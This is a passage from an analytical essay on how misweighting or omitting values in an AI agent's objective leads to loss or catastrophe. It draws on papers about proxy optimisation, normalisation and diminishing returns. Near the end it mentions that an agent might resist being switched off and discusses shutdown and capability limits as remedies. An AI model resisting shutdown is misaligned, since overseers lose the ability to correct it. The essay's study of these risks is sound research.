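The agent causes the crash. The researchers can use a looser test if people rate some states as perfect, because a catastrophic function must then also be wrong about all of those states.

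The second version has a continuous range of states, and the test limits how often the two functions may differ by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function can pass however strict the tolerance and the frequency limit are. Their construction adds a very thin spike at the worst state. A random sample of states will almost never hit the spike, but a powerful optimiser will find it. This is consistent with the 2ε bound, which permits the loss of everything because the error at the top of the spike is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

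Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that such functions exist. They describe the spike as not particularly natural and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. They consider a distribution that favours simple functions, but the estimate then depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

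Their third version is the closest to underweighting. In it, human value depends on several attributes, and training guarantees that the agent values more of each one, so none can be omitted. The agent can still end up anywhere on the Pareto boundary, including the point on it that people like least. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some value function that increases with both, the agent will sacrifice satisfaction completely.

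Suppose the restaurant can reach any combination of meals m and satisfaction s with m² + s² ≤ 1, and the agent maximises m + s²/4. Raising satisfaction from zero to a small s reduces meals by about s²/2 and adds only s²/4 to the objective, so the agent leaves satisfaction at zero. The agent values satisfaction, but the first units are worth almost nothing to it, which is the opposite of a steep loss.

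Suppose instead that the agent's objective gives satisfaction a loss of 1 whenever it falls below 0.1. Keeping satisfaction at 0.1 reduces meals by only 0.005, so a weight of about 0.005 is enough. Guaranteeing that the agent gives every component some positive weight therefore rules out very little by itself. To protect satisfaction, the objective must also contain the steep loss, and the weight must be above the threshold.

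### Is it only a large weight on another scale?

An obvious objection to the whole argument is that a small weight with a large loss is really an equal weight. Suppose A and B both have linear returns from 0 to 1, and somebody multiplies A by 99 and gives it a weight of 0.01. Each unit of A then adds 0.99 to the agent's score, the same as each unit of B.

The objection is right that a weight means nothing without a scale, and people who use weighted sums for practical decisions treat this as a basic rule. British government guidance on comparing policies, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, advises against setting weights by importance alone. For example, safety is very important in a family car, but it should have a low weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe. The guidance recommends "swing weights", which reflect how much people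 care about the difference between the worst and the best option on each criterion. By that method, if the collapse of one component would be 99 times as bad as the largest possible gain in the other would be good, the first component gets about 99% of the weight.

A change of scale doesn't alter what the agent does, provided that the weights change with it. Another British manual, *Multi-criteria analysis*, describes two ways to set the ends of a scale. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the available options, and a global scale runs from the worst to the best likely to arise in that kind of decision. The choice of scale should not affect the ranking. Suppose A and B have equal weights on a global scale, but every option today keeps A between 0.95 and 1 while B varies over its whole range. If the agent switches to a local scale, it must cut A's weight from 0.5 to about 0.048.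 If it leaves the weight at 0.5, it values the top twentieth of A's range as much as the whole of B's.

So the inequality wL > (1 − w)c holds or fails regardless of the units, but we can call w small only if the scale has been fixed independently. The most familiar way to fix it is *range normalisation*, which sets the worst level of each component at 0 and the best at 1. L then can't be more than 1, so the threshold is never below c/(1 + c). Making the collapse a hundred times worse doesn't change the threshold, because the unit grows by the same factor. A weight of 0.01 can protect A only if the decent option leaves B short of the best it could reach by no more than about 1% of its full range.

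The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. On a range scale, a small weight on A is enough when a small sacrifice of B can secure most of A's value. A steep loss makes this possible. If A loses nearly all its value in the last few steps before zero, staying a few steps above zero preserves nearly all of that value and sacrifices little of B. The example of the two lives meets this condition. Novelty and enjoyment both range from −1 to 1, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 leaves the threshold at 0.059. The component with linear returns that was multiplied by 99 does not meet it, because rescaling restores its true weight of one half.

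### Range or variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue against range normalisation. They want a scale that gives moral theories "equal say", so that theories with equal credence have equal influence on a person's decisions. In one of their cases, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying.

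Range normalisation makes a lie under the absolutist theory as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the utilitarian theory. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. If her family has four members and each life counts as one unit, lying gains four units out of a range of twenty billion. The formula then gives a threshold credence of about two in ten billion, and hers is fifty times that.

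The authors find this result incredible, but the same arithmetic leads a mind that barely values novelty to protect it. A steep loss lets a component with a tiny weight outweigh everything else, whether or not that component is worth protecting. Whether people call this protection or fanaticism will depend on whether they share the value.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer *variance normalisation*, which gives each theory the same variance (the average squared distance from its mean) across all the options. This reduces the influence of a theory that sorts most options into two widely separated groups, as absolutist theories do. Applied to components, it makes the threshold depend on how common collapse is among the options. Suppose A is either intact or collapsed, and B is spread evenly over its range:

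| Cost of keeping A, as a share of B's range | Range scale | Variance scale, half of the options collapse A | Variance scale, 1% of the options collapse A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.017 | 0.0034 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

On all three scales, a weight of 0.02 protects the component that takes little sacrifice to protect, while the one that takes a large sacrifice needs a weight of at least 0.2. The choice of scale changes the exact threshold, by a factor of five in the top row. But in this example, components that take little sacrifice to protect need little weight whether the scale is based on range or variance.

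Armstrong, who worked on the same problem with these authors, reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no method is best in every respect. He calls range normalisation the "dumbest" but finds that it has the best formal properties. Unlike variance normalisation, it gives the same result when somebody adds a duplicate of an existing option. In the example above, adding enough duplicates of the options that collapse A would raise the threshold under variance normalisation from 0.0034 to 0.017, although the agent could do nothing new. He also worries that variance normalisation gives different results when the agent learns irrelevant facts before choosing, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

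The advantage of a steep loss also depends on how often the agent resets the scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish narrow methods, which rescale for each decision, from broad methods, which fix one scale across all the decisions an agent might face. They prefer broad methods, partly because narrow ones can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A in successive choices. Narrow methods also prevent one decision from counting as more serious than another under the same theory, so they cancel the advantage of a steep loss, as Lockhart's proposal did.

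A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested setting the value of one extra dollar equal for every theory, which would avoid basing the scale on far-fetched outcomes, but he then noticed a flaw. Suppose a theory's value rises with the logarithm of the money spent on it. As its spending falls, the value of its next dollar rises, and the method reduces the theory's weight to make that value equal to the others again. The lower weight reduces its spending further, and in the limit the theory gets nothing. An agent that rescaled its components this way would remove the protection a steep loss provides as the loss approached.

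## How diminishing returns divide resources between unequal weights

When a component collapses below a fixed level, an agent can sensibly either give it enough resources to reach that level or abandon it. Most things people value fade more gradually. The tenth hour with a friend in one week is worth less than the first, but it is still worth something, and no single lost hour ends the friendship. With diminishing returns like these, the agent usually divides its resources among components, and a component's weight affects how much it gets as well as whether it gets anything.

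### The marginal rule

Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between novelty, with a weight of 0.3, and enjoyment, with a weight of 0.7. Before weighting, the first hour spent on either component is worth 12, the second 6, the third 4, and the nth 12/n. The agent gives each hour to whichever component adds more to its weighted score. Enjoyment's first two hours add 8.4 and 4.2. Its third would add only 2.8, while novelty's first adds 3.6, so novelty gets the third hour. After eight hours, enjoyment has had six and novelty two. Another hour of either would now add 1.2, so the agent gives one of the last two hours to each, and enjoyment ends with seven hours and novelty with three. If every hour were worth the same, enjoyment would get all ten.

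The general rule is that the agent spends on A until the last unit spent there adds as much to the score, after weighting, as the last unit spent on B. Economists call this Gossen's second law, after the nineteenth-century economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen. If A gets a worth of f(x) from its share x of the budget, and B gets g(1 − x) from the rest, the rule is

w·f′(x) = (1 − w)·g′(1 − x),

where f′ and g′ are the worth of one more small unit of spending.

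The rule breaks down at the edge. If even the first unit spent on A adds less than the last unit spent on B, A gets nothing. So A gets something only if

w > g′(1)/(g′(1) + f′(0)).

This has the same form as the threshold c/(c + L) for a sudden loss, but compares single units of spending. Suppose B has linear returns and A is worth log(1 + 99x)/log 100, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and reaches half its height with 9% of the budget. The first unit spent on A is worth 21.5 times as much as a unit spent on B, so the threshold is about 0.044. An agent that gives A a weight of 0.04 spends nothing on it, even though A's returns diminish steeply.

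If the value of an extra unit of A grows without limit as the amount of A approaches zero, the threshold is zero and any positive weight secures some spending on A. Economists often build this property into growth models, as one of the "Inada conditions", to keep a modelled economy from ending up with no capital. The property does not protect a component that the objective omits, because a weight of zero cancels any value, however large.

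The property is a strong assumption about amounts near zero, where people have little experience. Some goods seem to work the opposite way at such amounts. One minute a year with someone is hardly a friendship, so the first minute may be worth nothing.

### One number for the shape of returns

A single number, p, can describe a whole family of curves. A component that gets a share x is worth x^p/p, or log x when p is 0, and its next small unit is worth x^(p−1). Returns are linear at p = 1 and diminish faster as p falls. If both components follow the same curve, the marginal rule gives

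x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/(1−p)).

| Returns | Share of A at w = 0.4 | At w = 0.1 | At w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root (p = 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |
| Logarithmic (p = 0) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| p = −1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| p = −3 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Pure minimum (the limit as p falls) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With logarithmic returns, a component's share of the budget equals its weight. Square-root returns exaggerate the difference in weights, so a nine-to-one advantage in weight becomes 81 to one in spending. When p is below 0, the difference shrinks, and at p = −1 the same advantage becomes only three to one. As p approaches minus infinity, the agent looks only at whichever component is lower, so it keeps the two equal whatever their weights, as long as neither weight is zero.

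The weights in this table set the rate at which an agent would trade A for B when it has the same amount of each. With a weight of 0.1 on A, it would give up nine small units of A for one of B. Range normalisation can't be used with the logarithm or with negative p, because a level of zero is then infinitely bad.

Shares change fastest when returns are nearly linear and the weights nearly equal. At a weight of 0.49, A gets nothing with linear returns, 1.8% of the budget at p = 0.99 and 40% at p = 0.9. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) reports the same sensitivity in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy by trial and reward. When this family is used to combine the rewards of several groups of people, small changes in p can lead to very different policies. The paper therefore computes a small set of policies such that, for every p,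 at least one comes within a chosen factor of the best score. People don't have to fix p in advance, but they still have to choose a policy from the set.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish between applying the curve to the outcome of each run and applying it to the average over many runs. Suppose a fair coin decides whether almost the whole budget goes to A or to B. On average each gets half, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5, as high as for an even split. If the minimum is applied to each run instead, it is always close to zero. Researchers generally prefer to apply the curve to each run when the result of a single run is what matters. An objective for the whole future is surely such a case, because the future happens only once.

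### What a positive weight guarantees

Network engineers use the same family to share capacity among connections, with a parameter α equal to 1 − p. In *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem*, Allybokus, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2018) look for the least that a connection can get. With any α above zero, the best allocation gives some capacity to every connection with a positive weight. Logarithmic returns give a much stronger guarantee, known as midpoint domination. Each connection gets at least its share of the total weight multiplied by its maximum, which is what it would get if all the others got nothing.

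The proof is short. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024), which applies the same curves to sharing energy, gives the property on which it depends. At the best allocation under logarithmic returns, a move towards any other feasible allocation produces percentage changes that add up to zero or less. With unequal weights, the sum is a weighted one. Let x be what A gets at the best allocation and b the most it could get. Moving towards the allocation that gives A everything changes A by (b − x)/x and everything else by −1, so

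w(b − x)/x − (1 − w) ≤ 0,

and therefore x ≥ wb. A weight of 0.1 guarantees a tenth of the maximum, whereas with linear returns a weight below one half guarantees nothing. The argument does assume that the agent can move part of the way from one allocation to another.

Allybokus and colleagues sharpen the guarantee by counting only the weights of connections that compete for the same links. Suppose a component with a weight of 0.01 shares its resources only with components whose weights add up to 0.09. It then gets at least a tenth of its maximum, whatever the weight of the rest of the objective. So a minor value is much safer if the dominant values don't depend on the same resources. With square-root returns and a single budget shared by all components, their formula guarantees a component only a fraction of the budget equal to the square of its weight. At a weight of 0.1 that is 1%, just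 below the 1.2% in the table.

### How little "some" can be

The guarantee is weaker still when only A has diminishing returns. Suppose A is worth √x, where x is its share of the budget, B's worth is linear in its own share, both range from 0 to 1, and w is 0.01. The marginal rule is then 0.005/√x = 0.99, so A gets about 0.0026% of the budget and its worth reaches only 0.005. A's marginal worth is unbounded near zero, so the agent spends something on A, but it falls so quickly that the agent stops almost at once. If A has logarithmic returns instead, it gets about 1% of the budget.

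Square-root and logarithmic returns differ so much because, although both are steep near zero, only the square root limits the total loss from giving up A. Having no A is 1 worse than having the maximum under the square root, but infinitely worse under the logarithm. An agent can therefore nearly abandon A under the square root without lowering its score much, but under the logarithm each further halving of A lowers the score by the same amount.

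A larger budget does not increase the amount A receives if B's returns stay linear. The budget does not appear in the equation 0.005/√x = 0.99, so x is fixed and everything beyond it goes to B. If the budget grows a hundredfold, A's share falls to a hundredth of what it was. The same happens if A's returns are logarithmic. If both components follow the same curve, A keeps its share as the budget grows. A's share therefore depends on B's returns as much as on its own, and an agent that wants paperclips without limit leaves a fixed amount for the other components.

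A variable fares even worse when it takes more resources to raise. In an earlier post by Armstrong, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an agent divides a budget among about a thousand variables with diminishing returns. Some are "stiff", needing 40 times as much investment to reach the same value. When the agent maximises the expected average of the variables that people care about, it leaves the stiff ones barely above zero. Armstrong objects that people would lose a great deal, since the stiff variables probably include things they care about. He also tries replacing the average with a minimum, which makes the agent much more cautious.

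In the power family, p determines whether needing more resources per unit counts against a component. Suppose two components have equal weights, but one needs 40 times as many resources per unit. With square-root returns, the agent gives that component one fortieth as many resources as the other. With logarithmic returns, it gives both the same amount. At p = −1 it gives the more demanding component about six times as much, and with a pure minimum 40 times as much. A higher requirement therefore acts like a smaller weight when p is above 0, while the agent partly makes up for it when p is below 0.

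### Weights measured from small trades

A small trade shows how much a person values a little more of something, given how much they already have. Suppose a person values A and B equally, with logarithmic returns, and has 90 units of A and 10 of B. The person would be roughly indifferent to trading 0.9 units of A for 0.1 of B, because each is a 1% change. An observer who assumed linear returns would conclude that A has a weight of 0.1. If A later fell to 1 unit while B stayed at 10, the person would trade small amounts of B for A at a rate of up to 10 to 1, and the same observer would conclude that A has a weight of 0.91.

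This problem appears in the paradox of value, which Adam Smith made famous: water is far more useful than diamonds but costs far less. Water is cheaper because prices reflect the value of one more unit, and most people already have plenty of water. A system that learned its objective from prices would give water a small weight, and if that objective were linear, the weight would stay the same in a drought.

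In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong states the point as a test of linearity. If two small changes to a world together leave it as good as before, he expects that changes a million times as large would typically leave it much worse. In the example of A and B, multiplying the exchange by 90 is enough to leave the person much worse off. The person loses 81 units of A and gains 9 of B, which is as bad as losing more than half of both.

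Asking people directly about importance does not solve the problem. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* tested whether people's weights grow with the range of outcomes at stake, as they should when the worst and best available outcomes set the scale. Weights that people stated directly, as judgements of importance, did not change with the range. We can therefore infer little from such a weight about how much the person would sacrifice in a particular choice.

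People mostly trade when the most basic things are plentiful, so weights inferred from small trades predictably understate how much those things matter. Few people have ever had to pay for breathable air, for example. An agent that learned a low weight for air from such behaviour would do no harm while air stayed plentiful, because its exchange rate between air and other goods would be about right. It would become dangerous once it was powerful enough to make air scarce.

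### The robot with diminishing returns

Armstrong's robot, which gave one side everything because of a 50.1% probability, behaves differently when its returns diminish. In his modified version, a robot that has already spent n turns on a square gets a reward of 1/(log n + 1) for the next turn there, instead of 1. He also adds a discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, no policy would be best, because maximizing reward would require spending infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right.

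Armstrong says that for any discount rate, and any positive probabilities for the two reward functions, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often. As the robot stays on one side, the reward for each further turn there falls towards zero, while a turn on the other side keeps its value, so the robot eventually crosses over.

The robot can visit a side infinitely often and still go there very rarely. The examples here use natural logarithms, count the first turn on each side as worth 1, and ignore the turns lost in crossing. At 50.1% and 49.9%, the robot divides its first million turns about 51 to 49. At 90% and 10%, it spends about 3,000 turns on the left before its first visit to the right. By its tenth turn on the right, it has spent about three trillion on the left. At 99% and 1%, the first visit to the right comes after more than 10^42 turns, which at one turn per second would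 take far longer than the universe has existed.

Mildly diminishing returns resolve the original complaint, that a difference of 0.2 percentage points should not decide everything, but a function with a very small probability still gets very little. As Armstrong notes, these returns are almost linear, especially after many turns.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to learn, and that an agent that gets the rate wrong may make a slightly milder form of the mistake it would make by assuming linear returns. Averaging over several candidate shapes doesn't obviously help, because the candidates whose returns diminish most slowly will tend to dominate. At a million units, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14. Armstrong answered that the agent should put the candidates on a common scale before averaging them. That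 stops the square root from dominating just because its values are larger, but the agent's choices then depend on the scale it uses.

### When the trade-off leaves no good middle

Diminishing returns protect a small weight by making a compromise attractive, so they work only if a decent compromise is available. When an agent splits a budget between A and B, the possible levels of A and B lie on a straight line from all A to all B. Plotting the worth of each component under square-root returns turns that line into a quarter circle, and an even split gives each component a worth of 0.71 instead of 0.5. The rounded shape of the frontier that Armstrong describes can therefore come from the returns as well as from the options themselves. The commenter who described tipping points on straight frontiers added that ignoring diminishing returns bends the boundary the wrong way.

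The frontier may also curve inward when two activities, A and B, interfere with each other. Quiet study and loud music in one house, for example, might interfere so much that an even compromise leaves each at a quarter of its maximum. If their possible levels a and b satisfy √a + √b = 1, an agent with linear returns always picks one of the extremes. Square-root returns only straighten the frontier, so the activity with the larger weight still gets everything. With logarithmic returns the agent compromises, but a weight of 0.1 leaves A at 1% of its maximum. The guarantee of a tenth fails because moving halfway between two allocations no longer yields half the benefit of each.

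Armstrong expects the worst frontiers when reward functions are antagonistic, meaning that success for one is failure for the other. He distinguishes this from competition over resources, where people with different aims can often both gain by trading. His example of antagonism is the conflict between keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism. He first described the problem as negative-sum, but a commenter pointed out that the rewards in his antagonistic case (1.5 and −0.1) add up to more than those in his friendly one (0.7 and 0.5), and Armstrong agreed and corrected the post. The commenter thought the problem was that one function ends up lower than if the agent had done nothing.

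Curvature cannot settle a single choice between the two options in Armstrong's antagonistic case. If the same curve f converts both rewards into worth, the option that favours the left-hand function beats the other by

(1 − 2w)(f(1.5) − f(−0.1)),

where w is the weight of the right-hand function. As long as f rises with the reward, the sign depends only on whether w is below one half. No amount of curvature changes that.

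A steep penalty for negative rewards does help if the agent can also do nothing. If a reward of −0.1 counts as a loss of 10 and a reward of 1.5 as a gain of 1.5, the agent does nothing whenever w is between about 0.13 and 0.87. This protects both functions from losses, but neither gains anything. If the choice repeats, the agent would do better to alternate between the two options, which would earn each function an average of 0.7 per turn, before accounting for the turns lost in crossing.

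Whether people and negative utilitarians could share a galaxy in the same way depends on what the negative utilitarians want. If they want as little total suffering as possible, leaving half of the galaxy empty gives them about half of what they want. If they value almost only the complete absence of suffering, a half-empty galaxy is nearly as bad for them as a full one. This steep loss rules out the compromise, so the side with the larger weight gets the outcome it prefers.

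## What underweighting costs when the objective does or does not contain the steepness

A steep loss deters an agent only if the agent's own objective includes that steepness. People might find life without friendship unbearable, but an agent whose objective treats friendship like any other good will trade it away for a small gain elsewhere. The steepness of the true value makes this loss worse for people but doesn't prevent it.

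### One true value and two objectives

Suppose A and B share a budget of 1, each component's level equals its share, and the true value is √(A × B). People care about A and B equally, and a world that lacks either is worth nothing to them. An even split is best and is worth 0.5.

One agent maximises wA + (1 − w)B, with w below one half. It spends its whole budget on B, so the true value is 0 whether w is 0.49 or 0.01. If the true value were the plain average of A and B, every division of the budget would be worth 0.5, and spending it all on B would lose no value.

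A second agent gives A the same weight but maximises A^w × B^(1−w). The logarithm of this objective is w log A + (1 − w) log B, so the agent has logarithmic returns, and A's share of the budget equals its weight. The true value is then √(w(1 − w)). The best possible value is 0.5, so the agent achieves a fraction 2√(w(1 − w)) of it.

| Weight of A | Value kept, linear objective | Value kept, product objective |
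|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best possible value is proportional to the budget, so 60% means that people are as well off as if an agent with the right weights had 60% of the budget.

With the product objective, small errors in the weight lose very little value. If the weight is off by d, the loss is about 2d², so an error of 0.1 loses 2%. The slight misweighting of satisfaction and joy that Grace described would be harmless in the second agent but could be ruinous in the first. At very low weights, the fraction of value kept is about 2√w, so cutting the weight a hundredfold cuts the value only about tenfold.

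An objective that is steeper than the true value can make up for a wrong weight. In this example, an agent that maximised the smaller of A and B would divide the budget evenly and keep all the value. But the extra steepness can also lose value when people don't share it. Suppose the true value is the plain average of A and B, the budget is enough for one unit of B, and a unit of A takes ten times as many resources. The best plan is to spend everything on B. An agent that maximised the smaller of the two would provide one eleventh of a unit of each and keep only 18% of the value.

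### Leaving a component out

At a weight of 0, the product objective is B. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this error in a general model. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and the true value rises strictly with each of them. Resources limit which combinations of attributes are feasible, and increasing any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

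If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy doesn't mention is at its minimum. Suppose one of them were still above it. The robot could lower that attribute slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions. This would increase the proxy, so the state was not final. The proof does not depend on how much people care about the missing attribute, or on how steeply the true value falls without it.

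Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four levels, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16, and no level can fall below 0. If the system raises revenue and engagement together, the total climbs to 20, when all four levels are at 5, and someone who checked the results then would conclude that the proxy was working well. As the system continues, the total falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach 0.

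Whether the harm has a limit depends on how low the attributes can fall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in which the true value is the sum of two attributes, happiness and beauty. A level of x for happiness and y for beauty uses 2^x + 2^y of a budget of 20, so each extra unit of either takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best feasible world has both at 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If beauty cannot fall below 0, an agent whose proxy includes only happiness ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0.

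An omission can lead to a worse trade when the floor is lower. With a floor of −100 for beauty, happiness rises to 4.32 and the total falls to −95.7. The agent gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness, and it would give up a million units for slightly more happiness.

A small positive weight stops this. Suppose beauty has no floor, and the agent weights it at 0.01 and happiness at 0.99. The agent spends 1% of the budget on beauty, which ends up at −2.32, and the total is 1.99. At a weight of 0.001 the total is −1.32, which is poor but finite. The agent maximises a weighted sum of levels, but each level is the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so its objective still contains the steepness.

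Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general condition for unlimited harm, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any chosen amount, the states that are worth at least that amount and that the resources allow, ignoring the floors, form a closed set with a finite extent in every direction. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is infeasible or worth less than the chosen amount. Under Compactness, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Without Compactness, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

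They trace the condition to what they call sensitivity, the amount of true value a person gains from an attribute per unit of resources. Compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute rises, under some further assumptions, chiefly that values and costs are sums of separate terms for each attribute. Sensitivity falls when returns diminish or when further units become more expensive. So the diminishing returns that protect a component with a small positive weight also help make its omission disastrous.

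If the feasible levels have limits, a proxy that includes every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates still leads to the Pareto boundary, as in the restaurant example of Cross and colleagues, so the damage is more firmly limited. The worst point on that boundary can be the worst feasible world only if no other feasible world is at least as bad on every attribute. Cross and colleagues describe regions with such a point as possible but unnatural. An agent that can sacrifice A for the sake of B could usually have destroyed some of B as well, which would have left a worse world.

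### When does an incomplete proxy do harm?

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it implies harm only if some floor is low enough. If beauty's floor is 0 and happiness and beauty both start at 2, the total is 4. An agent that maximises happiness alone raises the total to 4.25, so the person gains from the incomplete proxy even though Compactness holds.

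The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any true value with a lower limit. Neth replaces the sum of happiness and beauty with a function that ranks outcomes in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the agent neglects beauty exactly as before.

Neth suggests two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has some unmentioned attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is now above its floor, and every feasible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers may gain at first, but if the papers' significance falls to a minimum, the department may end up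 with less research success than it started with.

The two conditions correspond to two measures of the damage. What Neth calls ideal proxy loss compares the agent's final world with the best one, and actual proxy loss compares it with the starting one. In the example of happiness and beauty, the ideal loss is 2.4, so it would be worth giving up to that much to find out the true value and maximise it instead. The actual loss is 1.75 if both attributes start at 3, and −0.25, a gain for the person, if both start at 2.

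Steepness in the true value makes Actual Balance easier to satisfy. If the true value is √(A × B) and the proxy omits A, any starting point with some of each is better than where the agent ends. If the true value is instead the plain average, an agent that starts from an even division of the whole budget does no harm by moving everything to B. Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, but this is less convincing for people who already lack most of what they need.

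Harm can also be catastrophic when the true value has limits at both ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, confine the true value to between −1 and 1 and compare an agent's results with those of a policy chosen without any information about the world or about what people want. Such a policy tends to be useless but harmless; an untrained robot, for example, falls over and stays there. A very capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal would do much worse, because it would rearrange the world. Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two outcomes. Under their conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed objective about outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true value.

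They measure the error in bits, and by that measure a wrong weight is probably much easier to correct than an omission. Stating a weight to the nearest hundredth takes about seven bits, while describing what counts as friendship would take far more. They propose limiting the agent's capability, and they prove that the right limit avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

### Repairing the proxy

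Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider several remedies. The simplest is to stop the robot from changing any attribute the proxy leaves out. The proxy can then agree with the true value in every state the robot is allowed to reach, so any gain in one is a gain in the other.

Another approach is to let the person change the proxy or switch the robot off regularly. If the robot might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for almost no gain, the only safe course is to switch it off at once. This approach therefore assumes an efficient robot, which lowers unmentioned attributes only to raise mentioned ones. If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy improve the true value. The person must update the proxy as sensitivities change, and the robot must not change the world faster than the person can react.

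These updates can supply the steepness that a single proxy lacks. Suppose the robot in Neth's example has used the whole budget, pushing happiness up to 4 and beauty down to 2. A unit of resources is now worth four times as much in beauty as in happiness, so the person tells the robot to pursue beauty instead. The case for putting a neglected attribute back in the proxy gets stronger as that attribute falls. Regular updates work better still if the robot may not change attributes outside the proxy. If the proxy also always includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, the world converges to the best feasible state.

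The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, doubted that these remedies were practical. One pointed out that keeping unmentioned attributes constant may be undesirable. For example, if the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, the robot will have to keep cutting the tree back. The same reviewer objected that nobody can calculate sensitivities without knowing the true value, and a person who knew it could give it to the robot. Neth makes the same objection and suggests stopping the agent whenever things start to get worse. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but Neth admits that the harm may be delayed or have some other cause, and that the agent may resist being switched off.

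Other reviewers questioned the model itself. One thought that the main theorem depends mostly on the assumption of strict increase in every attribute, and that it shows little more than that an agent can do unlimited harm if unlimited harm is available. The cost assumption matters just as much, because it excludes by-products such as the carbon dioxide in the earlier example. Another objected that the model assumes an agent that can perform arbitrary tasks, which no system could do at the time. That objection is weaker now that AI agents are more general. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) recommended the paper despite these concerns because it turned accepted lore into formal results.

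### Errors along steep directions

The loss from a small error is easiest to see near the best outcome. One participant in the discussion of Grace's earlier post suggested approximating the true value there by a quadratic function. Under this approximation, moving the world a distance d from the best outcome causes a loss of ½hd², where h is the curvature, or how sharply the true value bends in the direction of the move. A move of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.005 if h is 1, and 0.5 if h is 100. An agent that can move the world only in flat directions therefore does little damage whatever its objective, while even small moves in a steep direction cause large losses.

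How far the world moves depends on the curvature of the agent's own objective, which may differ from h. Call it k, and suppose the objective also contains a mistaken push e, the amount it wrongly adds per unit of movement. Underweighting a component produces a push of this kind towards its rivals. The agent maximises ed − ½kd², so it moves the world by e/k, and the true loss is he²/(2k²). With a push of 1:

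| Curvature of the true value | Curvature of the objective | Distance moved | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

Making both functions a hundred times steeper divides the loss by a hundred, because the agent moves a hundredth as far, whereas making only the true value a hundred times steeper multiplies the loss by a hundred.

This assumes that the push stays the same. Multiplying the whole objective by 100 would increase the push as much as the curvature, so the agent would move just as far. Steepness protects a component only when the curvature grows faster than the slope, which happens in the previous section's power family as p falls. At a weight of 0.4, the agent's division of the budget is off by 0.1 with logarithmic returns but by only 0.05 at p = −1.

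The objective's curvature must also have the right sign. The research proposal *Formalizing the fragility of values* notes that small changes to a convex loss function move the best outcome only slightly, but that a minus sign in front of the whole specification makes the agent seek the worst outcome. In the quadratic model, the reversed objective has no maximum nearby, so the agent keeps moving away from the best outcome for as long as it can.

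The quadratic also gets less accurate far from the best outcome. For the product objective, it predicts that a weight of 0.1 keeps 68% of the value, close to the actual 60%. At a weight of 0.01, it predicts 52%, but the actual figure is 20%.

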